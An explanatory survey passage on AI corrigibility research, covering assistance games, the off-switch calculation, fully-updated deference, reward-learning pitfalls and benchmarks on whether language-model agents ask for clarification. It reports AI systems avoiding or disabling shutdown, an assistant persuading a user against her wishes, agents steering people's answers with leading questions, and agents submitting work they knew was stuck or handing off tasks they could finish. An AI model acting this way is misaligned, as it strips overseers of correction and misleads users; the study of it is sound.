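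Language models' weights are usually fixed while they play a game, but the models can state a goal in words and replace it with another. In the winning ARC-AGI-3 plays described earlier, they corrected most of their wrong conclusions about the rules, so training had not fixed those conclusions in place. Shah and colleagues imagine a case where training has fixed a goal in place. A scheduling assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings in restaurants. When the pandemic comes, it still tries to persuade her to book a table, even though it knows she would prefer a video call. More evidence about what Alice wants therefore wouldn't help.

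## Correction by people and its limits

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed a kind of goal that would make the scheduling assistant respond to Alice's wishes. Their agent aims to do what a person wants but starts out unsure what that is, so it treats the person's objections as evidence about its own goal. Most agents that do real work have someone who can correct them, although an agent playing ARC-AGI-3 does not.

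### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

reward = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the environment, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ stands for what the person wants, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. It should use what it learns to help the person, without adopting the person's desires as its own. For example, if it learns that someone wants coffee, it should make them coffee.

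The person has a reason to teach the robot about θ, because both players benefit when the robot understands it. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that initially considered every value of θ equally likely would infer that the person strongly prefers paperclips, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot understands that this means the person values the two almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's two items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

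Solving such games is hard. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier experiments used small grid worlds and at most about ten possible values for the reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions, but only for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. For a version with repeated interactions, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best achievable reward in the long run. The results below therefore describe an ideal agent that real agents can only approximate.

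### The off-switch calculation

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value. It can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, by proposing the action and letting the person decide. A rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so the robot compares these two values:

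value of deferring = average of max(U, 0)

value of the best alternative = max(average of U, 0)

The first can never be smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Deferring works like the tests discussed earlier because the person's decision gives the robot information before it commits.

Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is what the person wants and −20 if it isn't. The table shows the robot's expected payoff from each option.

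| Robot's confidence in the action | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When the robot is 60% confident that an action is good, acting has a negative expected payoff, but deferring has an expected payoff of 6 because the person will block the action if it is harmful. At 99% confidence, deferring is only 0.2 better than acting. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.5, perhaps because it interrupts someone, the robot has no reason to ask once its confidence exceeds 97.5%.

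Now suppose the robot is 99% confident and wrong. Asking would save the person 20 points, but the robot still calculates the value of asking as 0.2 because it relies on its own mistaken belief. A confident agent is therefore less likely to ask, even when it is wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reports this pattern in a model of agents that can pass tasks to a more capable agent. As confidently wrong signals became more common, the agents asked for help less often, although they needed it more.

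Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making it doubt everything, because an underconfident robot is ineffective, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### When the person makes mistakes

The calculation assumes that the person always decides correctly. If the person is wrong in a fraction e of cases, deferring is worth 6 − 14e to the robot with 60% confidence, which is better than switching off until e reaches 43%. For the robot with 99% confidence, deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, and acting at once becomes better when e exceeds 2%. A person with an error rate between 2% and 43% can therefore correct the less confident robot, but the more confident one will act without deferring.

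Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the robot can also misjudge how far to trust the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

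Obeying every order would avoid the need for this judgement. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that does this with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. With a perfect model of the person's preferences, the second robot can always do better, because it can recognise mistaken orders. But if its model leaves out something the person cares about, it disobeys too often. For example, if a robot helping someone with the small game models only preferences about dots, it may dismiss an order to leave a dot and enter the frame, treating it as a mistake.

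Milli and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to give the robot a model with more features. Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient, but it still does better than one that obeys blindly. The other is to have the robot check for missing features. If it estimates preferences in a standard way, it should nearly always obey the first order, so an early decision to disobey suggests that its model is incomplete. This check can reveal a problem even when an agent is confident, because it tests the agent's model of the person instead of relying on the agent's confidence.

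### When the agent's model is wrong

An agent can be uncertain about its goal and still ignore correction if it is uncertain about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can cause this. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

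The faulty robot doesn't know θ and can learn about it from the person's orders. But the risky action looks better to it than the safe one for both values of θ, so no order gives it a reason to stop, not even an order to shut down. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50 points, which averages to a loss of 2.5 points per game over all games. The person can never gain more than 2 points in a game, so the average result is negative whatever orders the person gives.

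*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes another example of this kind of agent, an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only which colour people would like them to be.

Programmers could instead build in a rule that the robot must obey shutdown orders, whatever it believes. In Carey's example, the person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This yields 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. However, the rule fails if the robot can avoid situations where the person can shut it down. Rewarding the robot generously for shutting down doesn't help, because a working robot would then shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding shutdown slightly lowers its total reward, but not if avoiding shutdown slightly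 raises it.

Carey acknowledges that the off-switch result still holds when the robot's model is correct. But Carey argues that people should rely instead on one small shutdown module, because it is easier to verify than an agent's entire model of what people value, and because an off switch is most useful when the rest of the design has failed.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an AI may stop deferring to people once it has learned from them. *Problem of fully-updated deference* explains that an AI might defer because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But if their behaviour reveals what they know, the AI does better to learn it by observing them and then pursue the goal itself.

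Suppose the AI considers three goals equally likely, and no outcome satisfies more than one of them. Pursuing one of them right away achieves 100 points if that goal is right and 0 if it is wrong, for an average of 33. Shutting down is better, because people then achieve 60 whichever goal is right. But if the AI studies people first, it can find the right goal and achieve 90, since the studying reduces the result by 10 points. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid being shut down before it has learned anything.

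Making people's behaviour uninformative wouldn't solve the problem. If their behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal, the AI has no reason to think their decision to shut it down is a good one. If the AI can never resolve some of its uncertainty, it will learn what it can and then act on an average of the remaining goals. It will resist correction as much as an AI that was certain from the start.

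One reply is that this behaviour may be harmless. If the AI identifies the right goal, people get 90 instead of 60, so shutting it down would have been a mistake. The behaviour is dangerous when the AI gives the right goal zero probability, as described earlier, or misinterprets the evidence. On this view, the problem is the AI's initial beliefs rather than its refusal to defer.

This is a good reply to the claim that learning makes deference fail even when everything else works. But it also amounts to conceding Yudkowsky's main point, because people wanted the off switch as protection in case they had given the AI the wrong initial beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes that error more plausible, since an AI can't separate people's preferences from their mistakes by observation alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge part of the objection, noting that a robot with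 another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

### Influencing what people say

An agent that learns its goal from people may have a reason to influence their answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent may steer its learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve, refuse to learn, or make a choice that is worse than an available alternative under every goal it is considering.

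Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 if its goal is to clear the dots, which is easy, and 4 if its goal is to enter the frame, which is hard. If it asks a person which goal is right, it will hear "dots" half the time with a neutral question and 90% of the time with a leading one, because most people who want the frame will go along with the suggestion. The table shows the agent's average reward from each question under two ways of learning.

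| How the agent treats the answer | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the person says becomes the goal | 7 | 9.4 |
| The answer is evidence of what the person already wanted | 7 | 5.4 |

In the first case, the agent prefers the leading question because it will probably end up with the easier goal. In the second, the agent earns reward only for what the person already wanted. After a leading question, 44% of the people who say "dots" actually want the frame, so the answer is less informative and the agent prefers to ask neutrally.

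Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. It is unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to optimise. It is uninfluenceable if the agent learns its reward function by learning facts about the environment, as in the second row. An assistance game is uninfluenceable because θ is fixed before play begins. But a real agent would also need an accurate model of how its questions affect people's answers, and the earlier objections show how much can depend on that model.

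### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Other researchers have an agent ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar, which doesn't require it to doubt its goal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that may cause irreparable harm at any step. At each step, it can act or ask a mentor what to do. Its aim is to maximise its chance of getting through every step safely:

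overall chance of safety = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Each μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on one step.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The agent may learn nothing about one kind of situation from the mentor's advice in another, and it can't ask about every kind.

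The agent can do much better under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn, and advice about one situation must be nearly as good in similar ones, a property called local generalisation. The algorithm usually follows what it has learned. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and also whenever the situation differs too much from those in which the mentor recommended the action it plans to take. As the number of steps grows, its extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks.

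That share may fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues' bound on it is proportional to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Cutting this bound on the rate of asking to a tenth takes a million times as many steps with one feature and 10⁴² times as many with ten.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. An agent on its own can't tell whether an untried action leads to lasting reward or lasting harm, but a mentor may know. With a mentor and similar assumptions, the average gap per step between the agent's reward and the mentor's falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor.

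This approach could help an agent that is confident in a wrong goal, because an unfamiliar game would prompt it to ask even if it was sure about the dots. It works less well when situations that look alike call for different actions. The agent trained on CoinRun might not ask when the coin has moved a short distance, because the level might still look familiar.

### Whether language-model agents ask

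Experiments have found that language-model agents often fail to ask for clarification when their goal is unclear. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made parts of the instructions vague or removed them. Across five models and four harnesses, agents completed 77.0% of tasks with full instructions, 25.9% with an ambiguous goal and 13.8% with a missing one. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so some agents failed because they were sensibly waiting for a reply.

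To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with its average result under full instructions. The success rate, which counts only runs where the agent also obeyed the task's restrictions, rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 25.0% to 31.6% when it was ambiguous. This suggests that agents are more likely to ask when they have no goal than when they can guess one. Averaged over all the kinds of unclear instructions, agents also asked more often with one harness, NullClaw (26.6% of runs), than with the others (8.5% to 10.7%).

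*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of vague wording. Phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the information may have made the gap easier to notice. On one set of tasks, letting agents ask a simulated user questions raised the share that Claude Opus 4.5 solved at least once in three attempts from 47% to 78%. Agents differed in how often they asked, from 97% of attempts for GPT-5.2 on that set to none for Gemini 3 Flash on a set of software problems.

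Agents also asked fewer questions when they believed that asking would inconvenience the user, as the off-switch calculation predicts. In 300 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. The answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second.

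These rates vary between studies, even for the same models. On tasks from a simulated software company, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked a question in 87% of attempts and Sonnet 4.5 in 79%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which drew on the same collection of tasks, reports 52% for GPT-5.2 and 23% for Sonnet 4.5. When the models did ask, their first question came on average 43% of the way through their actions for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work on a wrong assumption.

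*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), reports the largest drop in performance. They put three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person about them. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask |
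|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The test is strict because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 13% of the time. But most of the models resolved less than 60% of the gaps. The GPT models resolved between 14% and 27%, and no model resolved more than 37% on the software tasks.

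The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The off-switch calculation explains only the first kind of failure, since an agent that knows it is stuck has a good reason to ask for help.

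Agents can't always tell what to ask from their instructions alone. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent may therefore have to start work before it can ask a useful question, but starting also gives it a chance to commit to a wrong assumption.

Training can improve these decisions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a small reward for each useful question, a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. However, they tested it on only 30 new tasks of each kind. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across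 vague and clear instructions together, it correctly decided whether to ask in about 84% of cases.

Making help easier to get can also cause agents to give up too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents a tool for handing a task to a person when a fault in their environment blocked their work. After they had evidence of a lasting fault, two GPT-5.6 models made about 11 calls without the tool and between 1.6 and 4.2 with it. But when the fault cleared after two failed calls, one of the models, Terra, sometimes handed over a task it could have finished, and its success rate fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.
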